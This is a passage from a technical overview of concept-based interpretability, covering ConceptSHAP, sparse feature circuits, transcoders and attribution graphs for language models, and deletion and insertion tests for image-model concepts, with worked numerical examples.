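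| Rule | $(v_1 + v_2)/2$ | $v_1 v_2$ | $v_1 + v_2 - v_1 v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sobol index | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the score for all three heads, but they are identical for all three, so someone who sees only these values can't tell whether the prediction needed both concepts. Insertion and occlusion together distinguish the heads. Large occlusion values with small insertion values indicate that the concepts work only in combination, while small occlusion values with large insertion values indicate that one could replace the other. The Sobol indices add up to 1.14 for the second and third heads, because the variation that depends on both concepts counts towards each.

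Interactions also appear when an explanation divides a probability instead of a logit. Suppose that two concepts each add 2 to the logit in a two-class problem with a baseline logit of 0. The probability is then 0.50 with neither concept, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. Insertion credits each concept with 0.38, but occlusion credits each with only 0.10, because the second concept adds little when the probability is already high. The two concepts together raise the probability by 0.48, whereas the credits sum to 0.76 under insertion and 0.20 under occlusion. On the logit scale, every rule except the Sobol index credits each concept with 2.

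### How far the contributions can miss the score

Even with an affine decoded head, the contributions add up to the rebuilt score, which may differ from the original one. Kůr and colleagues therefore separate two sources of error:

$$\text{attribution error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} + \text{additivity error}.$$

The attribution error is the gap between the model's score and the sum of the contributions and the baseline. The additivity error is the gap between the rebuilt score and that same sum. The attribution error is never larger than the fidelity and additivity errors added together, but it can be smaller because the two can partly cancel. Suppose the model's score is 10, the rebuilt score is 9, and the contributions and baseline add up to 7. The fidelity error is 1, the additivity error is 2, and the attribution error is 3. If the contributions and baseline added up to 9.5 instead,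 the additivity error would be 0.5 in the opposite direction, and the attribution error would be 0.5.

In the ResNet-50 experiment, the additivity error for the four methods with affine decoders was below 0.00002, which is rounding error. But the fidelity error for the predicted class was about 6 logits. This large error isn't surprising, because the dictionaries had at most 50 concepts for a thousand classes. Still, an explanation from such a dictionary would look consistent while describing a score several logits away from the network's.

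Kůr and colleagues also limit the additivity error for curved heads. If the slopes of $\gamma$ change by at most $M$ per unit of distance, then for insertion, occlusion and gradient times input,

$$\text{additivity error} \;\le\; M \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|u\|^4\big]}.$$

A straight head has $M = 0$, so this error is zero. For the product head, $M = 1$ and $\|u\|^2 = 2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, so the upper limit on the error is 2. The actual error is 1 under each of the three rules.

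In the experiment with the nonlinear decoder, this limit was hundreds of times larger than the actual attribution error, so it has little practical value there. It is also only an estimate, because Kůr and colleagues obtained $M$ by comparing slopes at sampled pairs of points. Their decoder uses ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, and no finite $M$ can account for that jump.

With 50 concepts just before the final layer, the additivity error was 0.09 for gradient times input, 2.40 for insertion and 4.46 for occlusion. Using more concepts made the rebuilt scores more accurate, but insertion's attribution error stayed nearly constant because its additivity error grew. A better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a better division of the score when the decoder is nonlinear.

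### ConceptSHAP

Yeh and colleagues' method, ConceptSHAP, uses Shapley values to divide the completeness score of the whole set of concepts among the individual concepts. Each concept's share measures how much it helps to recover correct predictions across a dataset, so it doesn't explain an individual prediction.

If $\eta(S)$ is the completeness of a group of concepts $S$ and there are $m$ concepts in total, concept $i$ receives

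$$s_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big],$$

where the sum covers every group $S$ that does not contain concept $i$. The bracket is the completeness that the concept adds to the group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the concepts in $S$ come before it.

This is the only division that satisfies four conditions. The scores add up to the completeness of the full set. Two concepts that add the same completeness to every group get equal scores, and a concept that never adds any gets zero. A concept's score under a weighted sum of two completeness measures is the same weighted sum of its scores under each measure.

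Exclusive-or (XOR) shows why the calculation considers groups. Suppose $m$ concepts are each present independently with probability one half, and the model outputs 1 whenever an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can't do better than guessing, because the last one decides whether the count is odd or even. Any set missing a concept therefore has a completeness of 0, and the full set has a completeness of 1.

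In any order, the last concept added contributes 1 and the others contribute 0. Each concept comes last in $1/m$ of the orders, so each receives a credit of $1/m$, or 0.2 with five concepts. Each would instead receive 0 if tested alone, or 1 if credited with what is lost by removing it from the full set.

In the NeurIPS peer reviews of *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), one reviewer objects that the XOR example is more pathological than typical, since some of the concepts usually provide part of the information. The reviewer also asks whether an algorithm could find such concepts at all, because it couldn't tell from an incomplete set whether it was getting closer. The example shows that scores for single concepts can miss a complete explanation, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

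A concept's ConceptSHAP score also depends on the other concepts in the dictionary. If a dictionary contains the same concept twice, the two copies share the credit that one would have received alone. For a classifier of 50 kinds of animals, Yeh and colleagues learned 70 concepts and removed one of each pair whose directions had a dot product above 0.95, which left 53. These 53 concepts form about nine quadrillion groups, far too many to evaluate, so the researchers estimated the scores with KernelSHAP, a regression method.

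They also calculated scores for individual classes by measuring completeness only on images of that class. A concept that seemed to represent the texture of grass was important for the squirrel, rabbit and bobcat classes. Because the method learns one dictionary for all classes, it can show that different classes rely on the same concept.

### The film-review experiment

Yeh and colleagues also tested the method on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. They used 37,500 reviews for training and 12,500 for testing, and found four concepts with a combined completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right 50% of the time, predictions from the concept scores alone were right about 88.8% of the time.

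To check that the concepts affected the output, they took the 500 phrases closest to each concept and added five of them, chosen at random, to the end of every test review. The average output before this change was 0.516, and a higher output means a more positive prediction. The table shows the result for each concept.

| Concept | Typical frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Average output after adding phrases | Change |
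|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| 2 | not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

The four ConceptSHAP scores should add up to the completeness of 0.97, but their sum is 0.901. Rounding can explain less than 0.01 of the difference, and Yeh and colleagues don't explain the rest. It may come from KernelSHAP, since a regression can miss the exact total unless it is constrained to match, or from calculating the completeness and the scores separately. Four concepts form only 16 groups, so the scores could have been calculated exactly.

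The 0.069 missing from the total could change the ranking, because concept 2 scores only 0.026 more than concept 1. If the missing credit belonged mostly to concept 1, the order would reverse.

If the order is right, concept 2 has the highest score, although adding phrases from concept 1 changed the output almost three times as much. Both can be true because the phrase experiment measures how far the output moves, while ConceptSHAP measures how many reviews a concept helps to classify correctly. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 may be better at detecting mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses.

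For example, suppose a model classifies 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. It outputs 0.6 by default and classifies a review as negative if the output is below 0.5. Harsh words such as "awful" lower the output by 0.4, and mild ones such as "not" lower it by 0.15. Of the negative reviews, 20 contain harsh words but no mild ones, 60 contain mild words but no harsh ones, and 20 contain neither. No positive review contains either kind.

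The model classifies 180 of the 200 reviews correctly, an accuracy of 0.9. The harsh concept alone is enough to classify 120 correctly, so its completeness is $(0.6 - 0.5)/(0.9 - 0.5) = 0.25$. The mild concept alone is enough for 160, so its completeness is 0.75. Together they have a completeness of 1, so their ConceptSHAP scores are 0.25 and 0.75. The mild concept gets three times the credit, although each harsh phrase moves the output much further. Moving a review's output from 0.6 to 0.2 gains no more accuracy than moving it from 0.6 to 0.45.

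A second criticism from a NeurIPS reviewer is that adding five phrases makes a review unlike anything in the training data, which could change the output regardless of what the phrases mean. The reviewer suggested adding random words as a comparison and accepted the researchers' reply, but the published description of the experiment includes no such comparison. The unusual input alone is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because the negative phrases lowered the output and the positive ones raised it, but it could still have affected the size of the changes.

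### The problem of a flexible decoder

The main objection to model completeness is that a flexible decoder can recover the outputs from directions that mean nothing to people. For example, the random directions that Schmalwasser and colleagues tried worked about as well as named ones. The model completeness error of Kůr and colleagues allows the decoder even more freedom. If a single concept has a different value for every image in a finite dataset, some function can map each value to the correct output, like a lookup table, and the error on that dataset is zero. Kůr and colleagues reduce this problem in their experiment by fitting the heads on half of the images and testing them on the other half.

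*Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) raises the same objection to earlier evaluations that train a complex substitute model to predict outputs from concepts. Part of the explanation is then inside the substitute model, where nobody can read it. The paper proposes checking that random concepts score worse than discovered ones, and reports that the earlier substitutes failed this check.

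Yeh and colleagues' method has two restrictions that partly answer the objection. First, it keeps the model's own head and trains only the network that feeds it, so the score depends on the original model. This restriction is weaker than it seems, because a sufficiently flexible network can work out the class from the concept scores and then output activations typical of that class, which the head will classify as intended.

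The second restriction applies to the directions. A regularisation term (an extra part of the training objective) favours directions that each lie close to a set of real image patches or phrases and differ from one another. This makes the concepts easier to recognise, but it affects only how the method finds concepts, so it wouldn't lower the completeness score of an unreadable dictionary from another source.

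There is also some evidence that the score depends on the dictionary. On the animal photographs, concepts that Yeh and colleagues trained for completeness scored higher than those from PCA, k-means and ACE, and much higher than concepts from the same method without the completeness objective. So the decoder could not make up for every choice of directions, at least with the numbers of concepts they tried.

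A more direct solution is to limit the decoder. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* replaces the complex substitute with a linear one, whose weights people can read as part of the explanation. But a linear substitute can perform poorly even when the concepts are exactly right. If the model computes the XOR of two concepts, a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations correct, even though the two concepts completely determine the output.

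Reporting results for both a linear and a flexible decoder would separate these cases. If the flexible decoder recovers the outputs and the linear one doesn't, the information is present but the list of contributions leaves out how the concepts combine. If even the flexible decoder fails on new data, information is probably missing, and in their 2022 overview Yeh and colleagues recommend labelling more concepts. If both succeed, people may still be unable to interpret the concepts. Yeh and colleagues noted in the original paper that high completeness with incoherent concepts may mean the network relies on properties people find hard to explain.

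## How are concepts combined across the layers of a language model?

The explanations so far divide a prediction among the concepts at a single layer, but the concepts at a late layer are computed from concepts at earlier layers. For example, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An explanation based on one of the last layers might attribute this prediction mostly to a concept such as "say Austin", which would be correct but not very informative.

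Some invented numbers show the problem. If the logit for "Austin" is 8, explanations at three different layers might divide it like this:

| Layer | Contributions to the "Austin" logit |
|---|---|
| Early | Dallas 5, capital 2, unexplained 1 |
| Middle | Texas 4, say a capital 2, Dallas 2 |
| Late | say Austin 6, Dallas 2 |

Each list adds up to 8, so each has attribution completeness. But none shows that "Dallas" led to "Texas", or that "Texas" and "say a capital" together led to "say Austin". Combining the lists doesn't help, because that would count the same 8 points three times. A fuller account also needs the connections between concepts at different layers. Researchers call a network of such connections a circuit, and usually call the dictionary entries in it features.

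A transformer keeps one activation vector for each token. Each layer computes a result from these vectors and adds it to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers copy information from one token's vector to another's. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers between them process each token's vector separately.

### Sparse feature circuits

Earlier circuits mostly consisted of neurons or whole attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), which often serve several unrelated purposes. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) instead used the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The circuit includes these errors as separate nodes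 so that it accounts for the whole activation vector. Each node is one feature, or one error, at one token.

To measure a node's importance, they compare two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the model reads the first input but the node takes its value from the second:

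$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Calculating this exactly requires a separate run of the model for every node. A faster method estimates it by multiplying the slope of $m$ by the difference between the node's two values. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes together, but the estimate is poor if the slope changes between the two values. For example, if $m = a^2$ and $a$ rises from 0 to 2, the true effect is 4, but the estimate is zero because the slope at the start is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore average the slopes at ten points between the two values, which would give 4.4 in this example. In Pythia-70M, using more points mattered mainly for the first MLP and the early residual stream, where the single-slope method underestimated the effects.

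They then discard every node and edge whose estimated effect is below a threshold. To test the resulting circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measure how much of the model's performance remains. On four subject-verb agreement tasks, fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. The comparison favours the feature circuit, because a single one of its error nodes can carry as much information as an entire activation vector. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model.

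A circuit small enough to read also leaves out a lot. Marks and colleagues annotated an 86-node circuit for choosing between "does" and "do" after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", and it preserved only 21% of the model's performance. The circuit still chooses the verb in a sensible way. One path detects whether the main subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. Another uses features that detect the clause's boundaries to carry this information to the end of the clause.

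### Removing an unwanted feature

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to correct a biased classifier. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies, but all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do perfectly well in training by detecting gender. The researchers inspected all 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. In some tests, they then retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

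The table shows accuracy, in percent, on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column measures how well the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so the ideal value is 50. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
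| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing the features and retraining worked almost as well as training on balanced data. Removing neurons worked less well, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose them. When they also used the balanced data to choose 55 features, instead of choosing by inspection, profession accuracy was the same (88.5%) and accuracy for the worst group was lower (62.9%), so inspection was a good guide to which features to remove. But the researchers had built the gender bias into the data, and someone who didn't know what to look for might not have recognised all 55.

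### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation vector contains, but not how the next MLP transforms it. Because the MLP is nonlinear, the effect that "Dallas" has on "Texas" through the MLP can depend on everything else in the vector. A transcoder, which has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, avoids this problem by learning to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

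If one transcoder feature affects a later one directly through the residual stream, the effect is simple to calculate. *Circuit Insights* (2025) writes it as

$$\text{effect} = a_s \, (d_s \cdot e_t),$$

where $a_s$ is the amount of the earlier feature, $d_s$ is the direction it writes to, and $e_t$ is the direction that the later feature reads from. Only $a_s$ depends on the input. Suppose that "Dallas" has an amount of 4 and writes along $(0.5, 0.5)$, and that "Texas" reads along $(1, 0.5)$. The dot product is 0.75, so "Dallas" adds 3 to the input of "Texas".

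*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens circuits, because models often repeat similar steps over many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained on one layer at a time produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can't show the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, as the longer graph did.

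### The replacement model

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text could differ. Small errors at each layer can accumulate in later layers.

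Claude 3.5 Haiku was harder to approximate. Its transcoder, which had 30 million features, had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model.

To explain the model's output on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model. At each layer and token, they add the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's approximation of it. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others, and the scaling factors that normalise the activations. The local model then has exactly the same output as the original. This doesn't show that the features are right, because the corrections would make the outputs match with any set of features.

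### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how information flows through the local replacement model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible output tokens. For transcoders trained on single layers, the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; d_s^\top J \, e_t.$$

The matrix $J$ combines all the routes from one feature to the other through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. For example, if a head at the last token gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.4, then $J$ includes 0.4 times whatever that head copies from "Dallas". For a cross-layer transcoder, the edge sums these terms over every layer that feature $s$ writes to. Because everything between the features is linear, a feature's input equals the sum of its incoming edges plus constant terms.

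The invented contributions for "Austin" come from this small graph:

- "Dallas" adds 3 to "Texas", and an error node adds 1, so the amount of "Texas" is 4.
- "Capital" adds 2 to "say a capital".
- "Texas" adds 4 to "say Austin", and "say a capital" adds 2.
- "Say Austin" adds 6 to the logit, and "Dallas" adds 2 directly.

The 5 points for "Dallas" in the early layer are the 3 that pass through "Texas" plus the 2 that reach the logit directly.

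Real graphs can have millions of edges, even for short prompts. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output. In the example, "say Austin" supplies 0.75 of the logit, and "Texas" supplies two thirds of "say Austin", so "Texas" has an influence of 0.5. "Dallas" supplies three quarters of "Texas" and also has a direct edge of 0.25, so its influence is 0.625. The error node has an influence of 0.125.

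By default, the pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence and the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses cutoffs of 80% and 95%. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such choices are arbitrary, and they affect how complete the explanation is. In a graph for one acronym prompt, stricter pruning reduced the number of nodes from 236 to 27. A score measuring how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for fell from 0.87 to 0.58.

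Researchers then combine features with similar roles into supernodes. When a model abbreviated the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" to "NDAG", three of its features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one because they all promoted the same later features and only the initial D mattered for the acronym. They group features by hand because no automatic method they tried worked every time. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work.

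Supernodes can also repair feature splitting, which affects transcoders as well as sparse autoencoders. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. A supernode can represent "say 'during'" on any one prompt, but it may contain different features on another.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study how Haiku completes the Dallas prompt. One path led from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "say Austin". Another led from "capital" to "say a capital", which also promoted "say Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed "Texas".

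The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested it by changing the features in Haiku itself. They inhibited one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" stopped the model from completing the sentence with a capital.

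They also replaced the Texas features with California features, which they took from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this answer, so the swap is good evidence that Haiku can use the state as an intermediate step. It doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on this step and how much on the memorised link.

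When testing a graph, Ameisen and colleagues typically try an intervention over several ranges of layers and report the range with the largest effect. They also hold activations fixed up to the end of that range, so direct effects on features in those layers automatically match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the resulting shifts in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but diverged further with each layer. Predictions about the next step are therefore more reliable than predictions about a long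 chain of steps.

Concepts can also combine in parallel, rather than in a chain like the one from Dallas to Austin. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph contained one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit, which together gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed. That would fit if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

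These examples are a favourable selection. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They say that even in those cases they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What error nodes and frozen attention leave out

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. In the small "Austin" graph, one eighth of the influence came from an error. In a representative real graph made with a cross-layer transcoder, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens. With transcoders trained on single layers, the figure was 37%.

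Errors can also hide the most important part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph could not show how those words had led to the refusal. A transcoder is most likely to fail on unusual inputs, which people may particularly want explained.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information an attention head copied, but not why the head copied it from one token rather than another. For some tasks, that choice of token is the main thing to explain. Haiku correctly chose B when asked in which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph mainly connected the letter B in the list of options to the letter B in the answer, and did not show why the model chose it over A or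 C.

The graphs also omit inactive features, although the absence of a feature can matter as much as its presence. For example, Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and known names suppress them. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan must include why these features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found the features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which worked because they had an idea of what to compare.

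### Graphs that explain attention

In July 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the graphs to cover attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that determines how much attention one token pays to another. If $x_q$ is the vector of the token that receives information and $x_k$ is the vector of a token it could take information from, a head's score is

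$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of learned weights. Writing both vectors as sums of features splits the score into one term for each pair of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j u_i\, u'_j \,(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{terms with constants and errors}.$$

For example, if the receiving token has 2 units of one feature, the other token has 3 units of another, and the bracket equals 0.5, this pair adds 3 to the score.

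In the multiple-choice example, some attention heads generally tended to attend to "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a choice between options. To check whether the model's choice depended on these features, the researchers then weakened them on option B and added them to A or C.

In a second case, Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

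The number of possible routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so the method also has to limit the routes to find out which heads carry an edge. Kamath and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. But effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and keeping those effects linear was the reason for using transcoders.

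Tokens compete for attention, so a high score for one token explains little without the other tokens' scores. In the multiple-choice example, error nodes hid much of where the "correct answer" features came from. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also divides attention scores among features and reports how much of each score remains unexplained.

### Replications and alternatives

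Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have reproduced many of the original findings on smaller, open-weight models. In their joint account, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B also activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features for a similar prompt about Dallas, again alongside a shortcut. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one model or one transcoder, though the replications share the method's basic assumptions.

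The same researchers found that transcoders can break up geometric structures in the activations. Other work suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but the graphs for addition contain separate features for particular combinations of digits, with no sign of the helix. A sparse autoencoder can similarly split the contribution of the circle of weekdays among many entries. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

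Other researchers question whether circuits need a learned dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits can be sparse even when their nodes are ordinary neurons, which would avoid the transcoder's reconstruction errors. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead changes the model, using transformers in which most connections are zero. This approach needs no replacement model, but it can't explain a model already trained in the usual way.

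### Concept pathways in image models

Attribution graphs also work for models that combine images and text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to Gemma-3-4b-it, using a transcoder for each layer. *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) had already connected concepts across the layers of image classifiers without transcoders.

The researchers studied ResNet50 with 50,000 ImageNet images. At each layer, they took the activation vector from one position in each image. They were more likely to choose positions that contributed strongly to the output, because common backgrounds such as sky would otherwise have dominated the data. They then clustered the vectors and used the cluster centres as concept directions, with eight times as many concepts as the layer had channels. Like ConceptSHAP, the method uses one dictionary for all classes.

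To connect two layers, they use generalized integrated gradients. The method rebuilds the earlier layer's activations from its concepts and scales all the amounts together from zero to their full values. At each step, it runs the activations through the network to the later layer and measures the target concept there. If $s_t(\alpha)$ is the total strength of target concept $t$ when the earlier amounts are multiplied by $\alpha$, the contribution of an earlier concept with amount $u_q$ at one position is

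$$u_q \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_t(\alpha)}{\partial u_q}\, d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average slope, as in ordinary integrated gradients. Adding the results for all positions gives the concept's total contribution.

For example, suppose a "bird chest" concept has strength $\max(0,\, u_1 + u_2 - 1)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the amounts of "feathers" and "round shape". If both amounts are 1, the strength is 1. Each slope is also 1 there, so multiplying amounts by slopes would credit each concept with 1, for a total of 2. Integrating the slopes along the path from zero gives each concept 0.5, because each slope is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second. These credits add up to the correct total of 1.

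This rule can handle nonlinear layers without freezing anything. But it starts from the rebuilt activations, so the calculation leaves out whatever the concepts miss instead of including it as an error node.

In one graph, a "bird chest" concept contributed to both the house finch and the junco. Such graphs show only a few of the thousands of concepts in each layer, and naming these concepts is as hard as it is at a single layer. For example, the image that best represented one of the junco's concepts showed a girl's head, but Kim, Han and colleagues named the concept "round head" after seeing that its ten closest examples showed the round heads of various objects. In a graph for a foxhound, they named another concept "rounded cone", although its best example was a folded arm.

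## How can such an explanation be tested?

Kim, Han and colleagues named a concept "round head" after looking at its closest examples. The name could be wrong because the direction responds to something else, and the contribution that their graph assigns to the concept could be wrong because the network doesn't use it. An explanation with either error can still look sensible, so a test is informative only if a plausible but false explanation could fail it.

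### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes concepts from one input in order of their claimed importance and records the model's score after each step. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds them in the same order. If the order is right, the score falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion.

In a photograph with a "bus" logit of 10, "wheel" might contribute 6 points, "window" 3 and "road" 1. Deleting the concepts in that order gives scores of 10, 4, 1 and 0, which average 3.75. The reverse order gives 10, 9, 6 and 0, which average 6.25. A random order averages 5, so an explanation that ranks "road" first does worse than chance. The test can also reveal a missing concept, because deleting every concept in a dictionary that lacks "wheel" still leaves a score of 6.

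The result depends on how the test removes a concept. The removal test for Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery erased parts of the image and filled the gaps, while other tests set a concept's amount in the activations to zero. Both can create inputs or activations unlike anything the network met in training. Suppose that the bus logit is

$$3 \cdot \text{wheel} + 2 \cdot \text{window} - 4 \cdot \max(0,\ \text{window} - \text{wheel}),$$

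and that in real photographs "wheel" is always at least as strong as "window". The last term is then zero for every real photograph. If both amounts are 2, the logit is 10, with 6 points from "wheel" and 4 from "window". But deleting "wheel" lowers the logit to −4, a drop of 14. The extra 8 points come from a part of the formula that no real photograph activates, and they make "wheel" look more than twice as important as it is.

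A further problem is that removing one concept can also change another if their directions overlap. Suppose "wheel" is $(1, 0)$, "window" is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activations are $(1, 2)$. Setting the first coordinate to zero removes "wheel", but it also lowers the dot product with "window" from 2.2 to 1.6. Keeping that dot product at 2.2 requires the activations $(0, 2.75)$, so the second coordinate rises even though nothing was added to the picture. With the class weights $(2, 1)$, the logit falls from 4 to 2 under the first method and to 2.75 under the second.

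In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, one way Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) removed a concept was to rebuild the activations from a few words, as SpLiCE does, and then set one word's weight to zero. For the image classifier VGG19, the rebuilding alone often changed the prediction, so they dropped the method for that network. A deletion test should therefore start from the score of the rebuilt activations with every concept still in place. It should also compare the result with the effect of removing random directions.

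Tests that edit images need a similar control. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) inserted a patch of grass into images, and the score for "Siberian husky" fell from 0.165 to 0.117. A black patch lowered it to 0.143, so almost half of the drop did not depend on the grass. For "Alaskan malamute", the grass raised the score from 0.080 to 0.100, while the black patch lowered it to 0.071. The grass therefore had its own effect, but without the black patch, the husky scores would have exaggerated it.

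### Rebuilding a class from borrowed parts

Herdt and Otero Baguer also devised a kind of insertion test that uses real image crops. For each ImageNet class, they took 500 images that the network assigned to the class, kept the activations that raised the class's score, and used NMF to factor them into four concepts. They then searched 11.5 million crops of training images for the closest match to each concept, stacked the four matches into one image, and checked whether the network assigned it to the class.

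For a ResNet50, this worked for 996 of the 1,000 classes. But the network might have recognised the class in the individual crops, so Herdt and Otero Baguer repeated the test without any crop that the network assigned to the class. It still worked for 911 classes. For "basketball", the network classified the four crops separately as a jack-o'-lantern, two volleyballs and a horizontal bar, but it classified the combined image as basketball with a confidence of 0.96. Two of the crops, a numbered jersey and feet on a sports hall floor, were enough for a confidence of 0.87. The researchers take this as a sign of bias, since neither crop shows a basketball.

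The combined image for "Alaskan malamute" clearly failed this test, scoring 0.26 for that class and 0.42 for "Siberian husky". Herdt and Otero Baguer recommend discarding any explanation that fails. They then trained a linear classifier to separate activations typical of the two breeds and used it to select the activations for the factorisation. The new combined image scored 0.81 for "Alaskan malamute".

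Passing the test shows that the examples together contain enough evidence for the network to predict the class. It doesn't show that people would name that evidence correctly, because the network could be responding to the jersey's texture rather than its number. It also doesn't show that all four concepts are needed, as the basketball example shows.

### Recovering planted concepts

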